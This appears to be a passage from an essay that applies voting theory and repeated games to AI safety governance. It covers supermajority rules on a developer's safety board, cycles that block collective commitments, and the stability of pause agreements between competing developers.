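| 9 | 7 | 7 |

Requiring eight votes protects the original threshold no better than requiring seven, and with eight the board follows the evidence only halfway. Requiring unanimity stops the board from following the evidence at all.

Voting one unit at a time limits the chair's proposal power. If a chair who wants a very loose threshold could instead make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer after the tests, he would get 4 rather than 5. The pivotal member's ideal is now 5, so she prefers 4 to the default of 7. She would refuse 3, which is as far from her ideal as 7 is.

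According to Dal Bó, the best supermajority rises as time inconsistency becomes more severe and as people's preferences become more similar, and it falls as the economy becomes more volatile. The nine-member board illustrates the first two effects. If temptation had lowered the median member's ideal by 3, she would have planned a threshold of 8, and the board would need an eight-vote rule to keep it. If the members' ideals ran from 3 to 7 in half steps, seven members would vote to move from 7 to 6, so the board would again need an eight-vote rule. If all nine members had an ideal of 5, no voting rule could preserve the threshold.

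A supermajority rule therefore depends on having strict members already on the board. Dal Bó's committee gets them by drawing a large random sample from the population. A developer that fills the nine seats with its own executives might end up with nine members who all want less than 7, and they could loosen the threshold even under unanimity.

Under the seven-vote rule, temptation also moves the threshold the same way evidence does. If a rival's product launch had lowered every member's ideal by 2, the board would have moved to 5, just as it did after the tests. The median member can choose a rule that offsets the temptation she expects, but anything that later shifts all the members' ideals together will still move the threshold.

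### Hard to loosen, easy to tighten

A seven-vote rule also makes tightening difficult. Before the new tests, the board was stuck at any default from 3 to 7. At 3, for example, only six members wanted to tighten. If the developer started with a threshold that was too loose, the rule would keep it in place. If the default is 7 and new evidence shows that models are more dangerous than expected, every member's ideal would have to rise by 5 before seven members would vote for 8.

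Since loosening the threshold threatens the promise, the board could require seven votes to loosen it and only five to tighten it. The board would then be stuck only at defaults from 5 to 7, and a rise of 3 in every ideal would be enough to move the threshold from 7 to 8. If the board let just three members tighten the threshold, it would reach 7 from any starting point, and the threshold would follow the seventh member's ideal up and down, as if she decided alone. The two requirements would not cause endless reversals, because if three members tighten the threshold, only six are left to loosen it, and loosening takes seven.

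*Mechanisms for the Control of Fiscal Deficits* analyses a one-sided rule under which a government needs a supermajority in parliament to run a deficit. Under certain conditions, this is better than both a strict rule and no rule. But if the government already has a large majority, bargaining for the remaining votes distorts what it spends money on, and having no rule may be better. Similarly, the chair of a safety board who is one vote short might win over a strict member by offering her a larger budget for her own research, and the threshold would then move even though nobody had changed their mind about the danger.

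One-sided rules may also discourage members from tightening. Suppose the default threshold is 5, the board needs seven votes to loosen and five to tighten, and a worrying test result raises every member's ideal by 1. Five members, including the median, now prefer 6. But the median member suspects that the result will be proved wrong by the next meeting. If she is right, her ideal will return to 5, but only five members will want to go back, so the threshold will stay at 6. Voting for 6 therefore puts the threshold one unit closer to her ideal today and one unit further from it in every later period. If her discount factor is above 0.5, she votes against. The board could avoid this by letting a tightening lapse after a fixed time unless a majority confirms it. That seems safer than letting a loosening lapse, because the threshold could only fall back to the default that the board had already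 promised.

In *Flexible Majority Rules for Central Banks*, Gersbach and Pachl make the required majority depend on the size of a change instead of its direction. Small interest rate changes would need few votes, possibly less than half, and larger ones would need more. They measure the change over a set time frame, which should make it harder for a chair to split a large loosening into several small ones.

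### Choices that the board cannot undo

A board can, in principle, tighten a threshold again after loosening it. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model run, anyone can copy them and no later vote will get them back. *Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2021) models a choice of this kind. A large electorate votes on whether to leave and votes again after each decision to remain, but a decision to leave is final. The numbers of voters who would gain or lose from leaving in the short term vary at random from period to period.

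If leaving is sometimes right, voters under simple majority leave too readily because they vote based on their own short-term gains and ignore the value of keeping the option open. A supermajority rule can correct for this. Even if leaving is never right, voters may leave only because they expect one another to.

To illustrate this second problem, suppose a large group is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Keeping them private is worth 0.5 per period to everyone. After publication, each person receives 1 in periods when they gain and 0 otherwise. In half of all periods 60% of people gain, and in the other half 20% do. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the weights private forever is worth 5. Someone who would gain today gets 1 from publishing now and can expect 3.6 from later periods, for a total of 4.6. So even people who would gain today would rather keep the weights private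 forever than publish now.

But suppose today's winners expect the group to publish the next time winners are in the majority. Waiting is then worth only about 4.35 to them, so they vote to publish. If they are 60% of the group, that is enough under a simple majority rule. A two-thirds rule would prevent this, because the winners never reach two thirds. Everyone would then have no reason to expect publication and would vote to keep the weights private.

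In this example, the group loses about 0.7 by using simple majority, and would lose about 9.7 if the discount factor were 0.99. Moldovanu and Rosar show that the loss from too low a supermajority can grow without limit as people give more weight to the future. In environments that favour leaving, the loss from too high a supermajority instead approaches a limit below 1, where 1 is what a winner receives in a single period. If voters expect an overdue decision to take very long, some will vote for it even when they would lose today. They do so only if they have a good chance of gaining later, so the prospect of delay would not persuade a board member whose opposition is permanent. Still, a developer that is unsure how many votes to require for an irreversible release should probably risk setting the number too high rather than too low.

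Moldovanu and Rosar also suggest a procedure that makes the exact size of the supermajority less important. Leaving still needs a certain supermajority, but remaining becomes permanent if it wins the same share of the vote. If neither side reaches that share, the electorate votes again in the next period. In the example, if the requirement is 55% and the discount factor is 0.9, the next vote has an even chance of keeping the weights private for good. This raises the value of waiting to 4.64, just above the 4.6 from publishing, so today's winners no longer vote to publish. According to Moldovanu and Rosar, the procedure works with any supermajority if leaving is never right and the future matters enough. If leaving is sometimes right, the group still has to choose the requirement carefully. The procedure also assumes that a vote to remain can be permanent, which is part of the commitment that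 the board is trying to create.

Supermajority rules can be useful even when nobody is tempted. *The Option to Wait in Collective Decisions* (Messner and Polborn, 2008) studies a group that can start an irreversible project now or wait one period, when its members will know more about how it affects them. If the group chooses its voting rule before it knows the project's cost, and all costs are equally likely, the best rule requires between about 63.6% and two thirds of the votes, rounded up to a whole vote, which is six votes in a group of nine. A tempted board would presumably need a larger majority.

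A high voting threshold can also speed up a decision. In Messner and Polborn's model, someone who thinks a project is good on the whole may vote for it at once, even if she would lose from it today, because it might not get enough votes later. Similarly, a safety board that expects a deadlock next year might approve a release early.

### Who protects the voting rule

A seven-vote rule is of little use if five members can abolish it. The six who want to loosen the threshold would first reduce the requirement to six votes and then loosen the threshold. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a voting rule "self-stable" if it would survive a vote held under that same rule. In one of their examples, California required a two-thirds majority for school taxes and bonds but only a simple majority for ballot propositions. In 2000, 53.4% of voters passed a proposition that cut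 the two-thirds requirement to 55%.

In the model, each voter knows how likely she is to favour change in a future vote, but not which side she will be on. Voters who are more likely than others to favour change want a lower voting threshold. If everyone is equally likely to favour change, they all prefer simple majority, even if that likelihood is very low, because each of them will probably be in the majority.

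If voters differ, there may be no self-stable rule. Barberà and Jackson describe a society of five in which three people want a change to require two votes, one wants it to require three, and one wants it to require four. Under a four-vote rule, four of them agree to reduce the requirement to three. Under a three-vote rule, three of them reduce it to two. But then the other two have enough votes to raise it back to three.

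A society can protect its voting rule by setting a separate, higher requirement for changing it. Requiring a simple majority for ordinary business and unanimity for changing the voting rule is self-stable in every society. The more familiar combination, a simple majority and two thirds, can fail. Suppose 11 people in a society of 16 nearly always want change and the other five hardly ever do. The 11 want a requirement lower than a simple majority for ordinary business, and they have the two thirds needed to adopt it. If the nine-member board requires unanimity to amend its seven-vote rule, the rule lasts as long as every alternative would make at least one member worse off, but a badly chosen rule could last just as long.

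The seven-vote rule is fairly safe during a dispute even if changing it takes only seven votes rather than unanimity. Barberà and Jackson observe that once people know which side they are on, those who want to lower the requirement are the same people who want the disputed change. If they lack the votes for that change, they also lack the votes to lower the requirement. The rule is more vulnerable between disputes, when members judge it by how often they expect to want a lower requirement.

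Dal Bó's model also explains why a board would adopt a supermajority rule in the first place. Even when members choose the voting rule by simple majority, they choose a supermajority rule, because the median voter knows that she will be tempted later and wants to limit what she can do then. An earlier version of the paper, *Supermajority voting rules* (2002), offers this as an explanation for why constitutional reform typically needs a supermajority.

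Messner and Polborn (2004), in *Voting On Majority Rules*, reach a similar result in a model without temptation. They consider reforms that cost money now and pay off later. Older voters are more sceptical of these reforms because they have less time to enjoy the benefits. When people vote on the majority that future reforms will need, they choose a supermajority. They will all be older when the rule applies, and so more sceptical of reform, which gives them a reason to make reforms harder to pass.

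A director might support a seven-vote rule because she expects to become more cautious or worries about less cautious successors. One who fears her own temptation would support it for Dal Bó's reason. But a director who expects to want looser thresholds and doesn't think the developer needs outsiders' trust has neither reason to support it.

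## Theory: why a group may fail to agree on a commitment

A board has to choose a safety promise before a voting rule can protect it. Directors who disagree about what the developer should do later may also disagree about which promise to make now. In *Collective Commitment*, Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici (2018) find that a group heading for a poor outcome often does no better when it can commit to a plan in advance. They find this even though they assume that any commitment would bind perfectly, so renegotiation is not a problem.

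An earlier version of the paper (2015) uses Rome's metro as its example. Most people agree that the network is too small. But digging may uncover ancient ruins that the city would then want to preserve, which would leave the metro unfinished. Suppose the voters fall into three groups of equal size.

| Outcome | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city finishes the metro | 1 | 2 | −2 |
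| The city preserves ruins instead | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| The city builds nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B and C will vote to preserve any ruins the city finds. If the chance of finding ruins is one half, digging is therefore worth −0.5 to A, 2.5 to B and −0.5 to C. A and C vote against digging, and the city builds nothing. A would vote to dig if the chance of ruins were below one third, and C would if it were above two thirds.

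A promise to finish the metro whatever the city finds may not solve this, because each of the city's three plans loses a majority vote to another. A and B both prefer the promise to doing nothing. But a majority prefers digging and preserving any ruins to the promise, and a majority prefers doing nothing to digging and preserving them.

| Vote | Winner | Who prefers the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the metro regardless, or build nothing | Finish regardless | A (1 against 0) and B (2 against 0) |
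| Finish regardless, or preserve any ruins | Preserve any ruins | B (2.5 against 2) and C (−0.5 against −2) |
| Preserve any ruins, or build nothing | Build nothing | A and C (0 against −0.5) |

This is a Condorcet cycle. Whichever plan the city is about to adopt, a majority would rather have one of the others.

### A training run with the same payoffs

The 2016 version applies the same payoffs to a legislature considering a moderate reform that some members fear will lead to a radical one. A developer's board could be in a similar position. Suppose the board is voting on a training run for a coding model that has a 50% chance of also being able to break into computer systems. If the model turns out to have this capability, the developer can either remove it before release or sell the model with it intact.

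Group A wants the coding model but fears the dangerous capability. Group B would profit from the model with or without that capability, but more with it. Group C thinks the run is too expensive unless the capability appears and the developer can sell it. Without a promise to remove the capability, B and C will vote to sell it if it appears, so A and C vote against the run. Each option loses a majority vote to another. A and B prefer a run with the promise to no run, B and C prefer a run without the promise to a run with it, and A and C prefer no run to a run without the promise.

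Outsiders who worry about the capability may be content if there is no run, but the same cycle would arise if the zeros stood for the developer continuing with its present, weaker safeguards.

The board can even fail to adopt a compromise that everyone prefers to no run. Roessler and colleagues add an option that is worth 0.5 to every voter once the project is under way, such as using the model only inside the company. If the model turns out to be harmless, A and B will vote to release it instead. If it turns out to be dangerous, B and C will vote to sell it. The board will therefore never choose the compromise in the later vote, and A and C still oppose the run. All three would prefer committing to the compromise in advance over having no run, but A and B would rather commit to removing the capability, and the cycle would continue from there.

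Early tests could end the deadlock. If the board knew in advance whether the dangerous capability would appear, it would approve the run either way. A and B would vote for the run if the capability would not appear, and B and C would vote for it if it would. But before the results are known, A and C each have an expected payoff of −0.5 from testing, so they would vote against commissioning the tests. If an outside evaluator published the results anyway, the board would approve the run, but half the time the developer would then sell the dangerous capability.

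### Why the cycle is hard to avoid

The general model has a fixed number of yes-or-no decisions, with chance events in between. A plan specifies what the group will do in every situation that might arise. Let Z be the plan the group follows without commitment, when members look ahead and vote for what they prefer at each point. For now, suppose simple majorities decide everything, including the choice between plans, and nobody is ever indifferent. Roessler and colleagues prove that if a majority prefers some plan Y to Z, there is a Condorcet cycle that includes both. If any plan beats all the others, it has the same results as Z. So either commitment is unnecessary, or the group has no settled choice of plan.

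The proof turns any other plan Y into Z one decision at a time, starting with the last decision on which they differ. The two plans are the same after that point, and Z makes the choice that a majority wants there, so the same majority prefers Y with only that decision changed to match Z. Repeating this for each earlier difference gives a chain of majority preferences from Y to Z. If a majority also prefers Y to Z, these preferences form a cycle. In the board's case, Y is the run with the promise. B and C support removing the promise, and A and C then support cancelling the run.

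The argument requires a condition that Roessler and colleagues call power consistency. If two plans differ only in one decision, the people who could impose their choice when that decision arrives must also be able to impose the corresponding plan at the start. Under this condition, the theorem covers supermajority rules, vetoes and decisions reserved for experts. Suppose a body of archaeologists decides what happens to any ruins and wants to preserve them. Under power consistency, the archaeologists can also choose between the two plans that involve digging, and the cycle is the same as before.

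The condition is also necessary. Whenever it fails, there are payoffs for which a commitment beats both Z and every other plan, though commitment may not help under other payoffs.

### Founders, boards and industry bodies

Power consistency fails for a single time-inconsistent person, whom Roessler and colleagues treat as a series of selves with different preferences. The present self alone decides whether to commit, but without a commitment, a later self alone would make the later decision. The commitment can therefore be clearly best, but only by the present self's standards. If the later selves could also vote on the commitment, the theorem would apply again.

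A founder who controls a firm and expects to be tempted to abandon a safety commitment can easily make one anyway, because nobody can outvote the founder. For the same reason, the founder can easily withdraw it later, unless they have given someone else the power to refuse the change.

A contract can also break power consistency by giving outsiders a say over something the developer would otherwise control alone, such as the pause in the earlier numerical example. The developer's favourite plan in that example is to win outsiders' trust and then break its promise, and they would never agree to that plan.

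A board whose members all expect the same temptation resembles the founder. The members can readily agree on a promise, but they have to vote on the promise itself. Lizzeri and Yariv's *Collective Self-Control* finds that, in a model where voters' time inconsistency is the only problem, collective decisions about consumption alone provide no commitment. A board that only votes on each release as it comes up would presumably gain none either.

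The theorem covers a divided board whose members vote on both the promise and the later release, and want the same things both times. Diversity can therefore prevent a board from agreeing on a promise, even though it helps a board keep one.

In an industry body, each company normally controls its own releases. Suppose two companies each get 3 if both pause and 1 if both race, while a company that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If each controls its own conduct, the first company can replace a joint pause with a plan in which only it races, and the second can then replace that plan with a joint race. Both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, so together they can return to the pause, which completes a cycle. Roessler and colleagues connect this conflict to the economist Amartya Sen's result that individual rights can clash with improvements that everyone wants. The industry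 body can avoid the cycle if a majority of companies can bind the rest, or if any change to the pause needs both companies' consent. Either rule gives a company some power over its rival's releases, which power consistency rules out.

The people who will make the later decisions may also be absent when the group commits. Today's directors might bind their successors, just as a government might try to bind the next one. Roessler and colleagues expect those successors to try to renege. They also think it is hard to justify taking away people's decision rights when the result could be disastrous for them. This objection is serious for AI safety commitments because later directors may know much more about AI than today's directors do.

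A different body could also make the founding decision. Suppose a foundation that shares group A's preferences writes the developer's charter before the board exists. The foundation values the training run at 1 with the promise and −0.5 without it, so it chooses the run with the promise. The charter would have to stop B and C from removing the promise later.

### A shorter list of options

By ruling out some plans in advance, a group can sometimes avoid the cycle without violating power consistency. Roessler and colleagues show this with a trade reform adapted from work by Fernandez and Rodrik. The following numbers satisfy their conditions. Everyone loses 2 at the start of the reform. One of three equal groups, chosen at random, then gains 5.5 in each of two periods, while the other two groups lose 1 in each.

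At the start, each group expects to gain about 0.33 from the reform if it lasts for both periods. But the two losing groups will vote to end it after the first period, and each group expects to lose about 0.83 from a reform that lasts only one period. So no group votes for it at the start, although all of them would like a commitment to keep it for both periods.

The commitment to two periods is part of a cycle only because the groups can propose exceptions for one another. Groups 2 and 3 prefer a plan that ends the reform early if group 1 turns out to be the winner. Groups 1 and 3 then prefer to add the same exception for group 2. Groups 1 and 2 prefer no reform to the plan with both exceptions. If a plan may not single out any group, the commitment to two periods beats every permitted alternative.

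An industry body could similarly require that every safety threshold apply equally to all developers. This would help if the developers were in similar positions and didn't know which of them the threshold would hurt. It would not help the board in the training example, where the groups want different things from the start and none of the plans singles anyone out.

### Directors with different amounts of patience

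Directors who agree on how good each outcome is can still disagree about how long to wait for it. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) use two people, Constantine and Patience, who have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 and choose whichever option gives them the higher total payoff. Suppose they run a company that can release a model now, which is worth 10 to each of them, or test it for another period first, which makes the release worth 15 to each. The table shows how they value these options on the day of the decision and one period earlier.

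| | Constantine | Patience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One period earlier: no further testing | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| One period earlier: further testing | 3.75 | 9.6 | 13.35 |
| On the day: no further testing | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| On the day: further testing | 7.5 | 12 | 19.5 |

Constantine always wants to release the model at once, and Patience always wants to wait. Although each of them is time-consistent, together they plan to do the extra testing and then decide against it when the day comes. Each additional period before the decision halves its importance to Constantine but reduces it by only a fifth for Patience, so plans for the distant future mostly reflect Patience's wishes.

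According to the abstract of the published version (2015), whenever people discount the future differently, every way of combining their preferences is time-inconsistent if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't make one person a dictator. Voting leads to cycles instead. In an example from the 2011 version, with numbers added here, three directors with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 compare three schedules of payoffs.

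| Payoffs in periods 1, 2 and 3 | Director with 0 | Director with 0.5 | Director with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

A majority prefers 11, 4, 16 to 10, 10, 10. Another majority prefers 12, 4, 13 to 11, 4, 16, and a third prefers 10, 10, 10 to 12, 4, 13. Each option loses to another, so the director with the middle discount factor doesn't decide the outcome the way a median voter would if the options lay on a single scale.

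In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal (2016) reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency requires sticking to a plan and also assumes "time invariance", meaning that the group ranks future options by the same standard at every date. Without that assumption, a group can give weight to both people and still keep to its plans.

To do this, it has to multiply each person's weight by their discount factor after every period. Constantine and Patience start with equal weights. One period later, Constantine's weight is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8, so the totals on the day of the decision are 13 without further testing and 13.35 with it, as they planned. But after ten periods, Patience has about 110 times as much weight as Constantine.

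Millner and Heal defend such shifting weights with a story about twins who share an inheritance. Ada spends her half quickly, while Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who still gave the twins equal weight would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, which most people would find unfair. The planner could avoid this by dividing the money once and letting each twin spend her own share. Directors can't divide the decision to release a model in this way, because they must all share one release date.

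Millner and Heal find time invariance the more plausible description of how successive groups of people, such as generations sharing an oil deposit, will decide. A board with changing membership is more like the generations than the twins. Even a board with permanent members normally gives each member one vote at every meeting, so patient directors don't gain votes over time. Millner and Heal are right that a group can be time-consistent without a dictator, but an ordinary board isn't set up to achieve this.

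### Choosing a promise and keeping one

These results are compatible with Riboni's finding that a committee can substitute for commitment, because he asks a different question. In the earlier trust example, nobody votes for a binding plan, and the rules for later votes make Z, the outcome without commitment, a good one. Roessler and colleagues take the rules for later votes as given and ask whether the group can improve on Z by voting on plans. The trust example also depends on meetings continuing with no known end, whereas their main theorem assumes a fixed number of decisions.

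The default matters for the same reason. Suppose the board in the training example needs more than two thirds of the votes to change the default. If the default is a run with the promise, it stays in place because A will not agree to drop the promise. If the default is no run, it also stays in place, because C opposes a run with the promise and A opposes one without it.

A chair who controls proposals can stop the cycle, but the promise doesn't always survive. If the chair can make only one proposal, and it binds at once, a chair from group A or B would propose the run with the promise, and it would pass. But if there are two rounds before anything takes effect, a chair from group B can get the promise adopted in the first round and removed in the second. C supports adopting it because, if the first proposal failed, the chair would have only one round left, and the run with the promise would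 then pass and be final. This is a small case of the agenda power that Ali and colleagues describe.

Dal Bó shows that even a simple majority would choose a supermajority rule. Much of the difference from his result arises because his members choose only among voting rules, rather than among all possible plans. They also expect to be tempted, which violates power consistency.

In an example based on one by Roessler and colleagues, five directors expect to vote on two waivers to a safety threshold. Each waiver is worth 1 to three directors and −3 to the other two, and nobody opposes both. Under simple majority rule both waivers will pass, and under a two-thirds rule neither will. Four directors prefer no waivers to both, so at the founding stage they vote for the two-thirds rule. But if the directors could also commit to specific waivers at that stage, a majority would prefer the first waiver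 alone to none, and another majority would prefer both waivers to the first alone. The two-thirds rule wins only because nobody can propose a single waiver when the rule is chosen.

A developer could therefore let a founder or a like-minded group choose the original threshold, then give a more diverse board the power to change it. This works only if the founders want a strict threshold. It is also much harder to set up when the board is already divided, because the directors would have to agree to give up some of their own power.

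## Theory: agreements among independent developers

When a safety board fails to agree on a change, its old threshold stays in force, but independent developers that cannot agree each do whatever they prefer. A developer that dislikes an existing agreement can also usually leave it.

This makes a refusal much weaker than it is on a board. Suppose two developers share a threshold that is worth 3 a year to each. An open race would be worth 1 to the first developer and 3.5 to the second, which expects to win. The second proposes a looser threshold worth 2 to the first and 4 to itself. A board member in the first developer's position could refuse and keep the 3. But if the first developer refuses, the second will leave, because 3.5 is better than 3. The first would then get only 1, so it accepts the 2. If the race were worth only 1 to the second developer, it would not leave, and the first could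 safely refuse. The agreement can therefore be no stricter than the member with the best prospects outside it will accept.

### Two developers who meet again and again

Now suppose both developers would lose from a race, but each would like to be the only one racing. In every period they choose at the same time whether to race, with these payoffs (the first developer's is listed first).

| | Second pauses | Second races |
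|---|---|---|
| First pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two developers choose only once, each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If they face the same choice in every period with no known end, a pause can hold. Suppose both follow a grim trigger strategy, pausing as long as neither has ever raced and racing forever after any breach. With discount factor δ, keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth 5 now plus δ/(1 − δ) later. Keeping it is at least as good if δ is 1/2 or more.

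The pause is then self-enforcing but not guaranteed, because racing is still each developer's best response if it expects the other to race in every period.

### Punishments that both sides would cancel

A second difficulty is that both developers would want to forgive a breach, since the endless race that follows is worth 1 per period and starting again is worth 3. But a developer that expects to be forgiven at once will break the agreement, because it gets 5 today and 3 in every later period. Like the contract with the investor, the threat of an endless race fails because everyone entitled to enforce it would rather cancel it.

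A better punishment gives the wronged developer a reason to insist on it. Suppose the violator must pause for one period while the other races, after which both pause again. The violator gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. This deters a breach if 3 + 3δ is at least 5, so δ must be at least 2/3. The wronged developer gets 5 during the punishment, so it has no reason to forgive. No other sequence of pausing and racing would make both developers better off.

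Two periods of punishment would deter a less patient developer, with δ as low as 0.46, but the violator must also be willing to serve them. If it races instead, it gets 1 rather than 0 today, but the two periods start again tomorrow. It then returns to the joint pause one period later and loses 3δ². It serves the punishment only if 3δ² is at least 1, so δ must be about 0.58 or more. A longer punishment isn't always better, because a violator would serve three periods only if δ were about 0.69 or more.

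If the developers can pay each other, they may still renegotiate, because together they get 6 from a joint pause and only 5 from the punishment. The violator could offer the other developer 2.5 to resume the pause at once. The violator would then get 0.5 instead of 0, and the other developer 5.5 instead of 5. If everyone expects this bargain, one period of punishment deters violations only if the discount factor is at least 0.8.

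Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, acknowledge that their model relies on a permanent punishment that the members would want to cancel. They suggest expelling the violator instead. The remaining members lose little from the expulsion, so they have little reason to reverse it. But expulsion only hurts a developer if membership provides something it cannot get outside, and a developer expelled from a pause is free to race, as it wanted to do.

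### Bigger prizes, slower detection and a last round

Small changes to the example can make the pause much harder to sustain, even with permanent punishment.

| Situation | Lowest discount factor that sustains the pause |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.50 |
| A lone racer gets 9 instead of 5 | 0.75 |
| A lone racer gets 21 | 0.90 |
| A developer can race for two periods before the other finds out | 0.71 |
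| A developer can race for four periods before the other finds out | 0.84 |
| After each period, there is a 20% chance that the competition is over | 0.63 |

If the chance that the competition is over reaches 50%, no realistic amount of patience is enough to sustain the pause. If both developers know which round is the last, each expects the other to break the pause in that round, so neither has a reason to keep it in the round before, and so on back to the first. The same happens on a board that knows which meeting is its last. This is a serious problem for AI agreements because a developer may well believe that the first company to reach some level of capability will settle the competition.

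Detection is easier to improve. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much defecting first raises a side's chance of winning the race. Either side can suddenly abandon an agreement based on verification, but the other can respond just as suddenly, so the defector has little time to build a lead.

### Whether racing alone really pays

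All of this assumes a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will. Suppose a lone racer gets a payoff of only 2 because it endangers itself too. Pausing is then the best response to a pause. A developer will pause if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do so, so verification only has to provide that much confidence.

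*The Manhattan Trap* adds that far-from-perfect verification could be enough, because a race is so much worse than mutual restraint. Whether it is enough depends on who bears the danger of a race. If the danger lowers the payoff from a joint race from 1 to 0.2 and changes nothing else, a one-in-six chance that the other side will pause is enough to justify pausing. But a rival's race also endangers a developer that pauses. If that lowers the pausing developer's payoff from 0 to −0.8, it again needs 50% confidence that the other side will pause.

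*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) derives which game the developers are in from the danger they face. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1. The safety threshold, which is the capability that current safety work can handle, rises at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. If the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own capability raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate β. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means staying level with the safety threshold.

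The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the actual, changing danger does. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), a firm does better racing forever than pacing jointly forever, so the firms can't sustain joint pacing permanently. If it is above (1 − g)α, all-out racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival always raced. Between these cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and a grim trigger can sustain pacing. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress lowers both, which favours pacing.

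Secrecy matters most in the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, after a fixed lag, so the firm can build a lead before its rival responds. With the discount rate of 3 and constant hazard of 0.9 used above, firms can sustain pacing with a lag about seven times as long as they could with a hazard of 0.6. They suggest that embedded evaluators, outsiders who track a company's internal progress, could shorten the lag. The firms in their model count only their own lost profits in a disaster, so firms that also cared about the public would find pacing easier.

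The number of developers also affects how willing each is to delay. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several labs that share the risk of catastrophe while competing for a commercial prize. Three labs under a common rule would accept an extra month of delay if it lowered the cumulative danger by at least 0.25 percentage points. One of those labs deciding alone would require 8.3 points. About 7.5 of those points come from the fear of losing the prize, and another 0.5 from ignoring the danger to the other labs. The requirement for a lab deciding alone falls to 5.0 points with two labs and rises to 10.6 with four.

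Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge to adopt the common pace would not hold. But each lab in this model chooses its speed only once, so the others cannot use the retaliation that sustains pacing in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Gan also fits the strength of the contest to an assumed racing speed, so the 7.5 is not a measurement. More generally, a pledge has to offset the prize for leading as well as the shared danger. In an idealized case, labs that publish every capability finding immediately slow to the common pace on their own because none of them can get ahead, though in practice foreign rivals would read the findings too.

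### What monitoring is worth

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries in which monitoring costs money and either country can refuse to join. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. Refusing the agreement means racing, so neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from a mutual pause over a race.

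Deterring a secret advance requires at least a 32% chance that the other country discovers it in time to respond. At 32%, the advance is worth 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no more than compliance. So deterrence doesn't require near-certain detection, but a 32% chance protects the public poorly if a country tries anyway, since the attempt succeeds 68% of the time.

The required monitoring increases during the pause. Computing power keeps growing, so a country that is behind could catch up with the paused leader more quickly. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors need to look harder to find a breach within the shorter time. After 18.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to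 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

These dates are illustrative because they depend on payoffs Gan assumes. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as decisive, although in the same calibration the original leader would still finish first. The model still gives a reason to review the inspection rules on a fixed schedule, because an agreement can become unstable even if nobody has broken it or changed their preferences.

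### Voting when nobody can enforce the result

A group of developers could create a body that votes on joint safety measures. But if a developer loses the vote, nobody can make it comply. Maggi and Morelli ask which voting rules members would follow without being forced to.

Suppose three developers vote on measures that work only if all three take part. Half of the measures are small, and each developer gains or loses 1 from such a measure. The other half are large, with a gain or loss of 4. Each developer is equally likely to gain or lose, independently of the others, and knows only its own gain or loss before the vote.

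If the developers comply, deciding everything by two votes out of three is the best rule, and is worth an average of 0.625 per period to each. But a developer that loses a vote on a large measure can save 4 by refusing to take part. If cooperation then ends, it loses 0.625 in every later period, so it complies only if its discount factor is at least about 0.86. Under unanimity, no developer has to act against its own interest, so the rule works with any discount factor, but cooperation is worth only half as much.

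| Discount factor | Best voting rule that the developers will follow |
|---|---|
| Above 0.86 | Two votes out of three for every measure |
| 0.73 to 0.86 | Two votes for small measures, unanimity for large ones |
| Below 0.73 | Unanimity for every measure |

A supermajority short of unanimity does not help independent developers, because an outvoted developer gains just as much by refusing to comply with a four-fifths majority as with a three-fifths majority. Dal Bó's supermajority rule works on a board because the board's decision binds the members who voted against it. Independent developers can either adopt a majority rule that the outvoted will accept or give every developer a veto.

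The discount factor here also reflects how often the body votes and how likely its members are to survive. Frequent decisions make majority rule easier to sustain, because a defector loses the next benefit sooner. Similar preferences also help, because cooperation is worth more to like-minded members, so each has more to lose by defecting. Maggi and Morelli also find that a growing organization may start with unanimity and later switch to majority rule, but never the reverse. They expect that, at intermediate discount factors, members who would do better than others without the organization would get a veto.

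Requiring unanimity protects a board's strict threshold because that threshold is already the default, but among developers with no joint threshold yet, it lets the most reluctant member block one. If each developer independently favours half of all proposed measures, a group of three will approve one in eight on average, and a group of six one in 64.

### Why a stable coalition may be small

In Maggi and Morelli's main model, a measure fails unless everybody takes part. A partial pause, however, may still reduce the danger, even for developers that stay out. The economist Scott Barrett's theory of environmental treaties deals with this kind of free-riding. As Gan summarizes it, such treaties work when their terms make both participation and compliance self-enforcing. The theory is known for predicting that stable coalitions tend to be small when cooperation would achieve the most.

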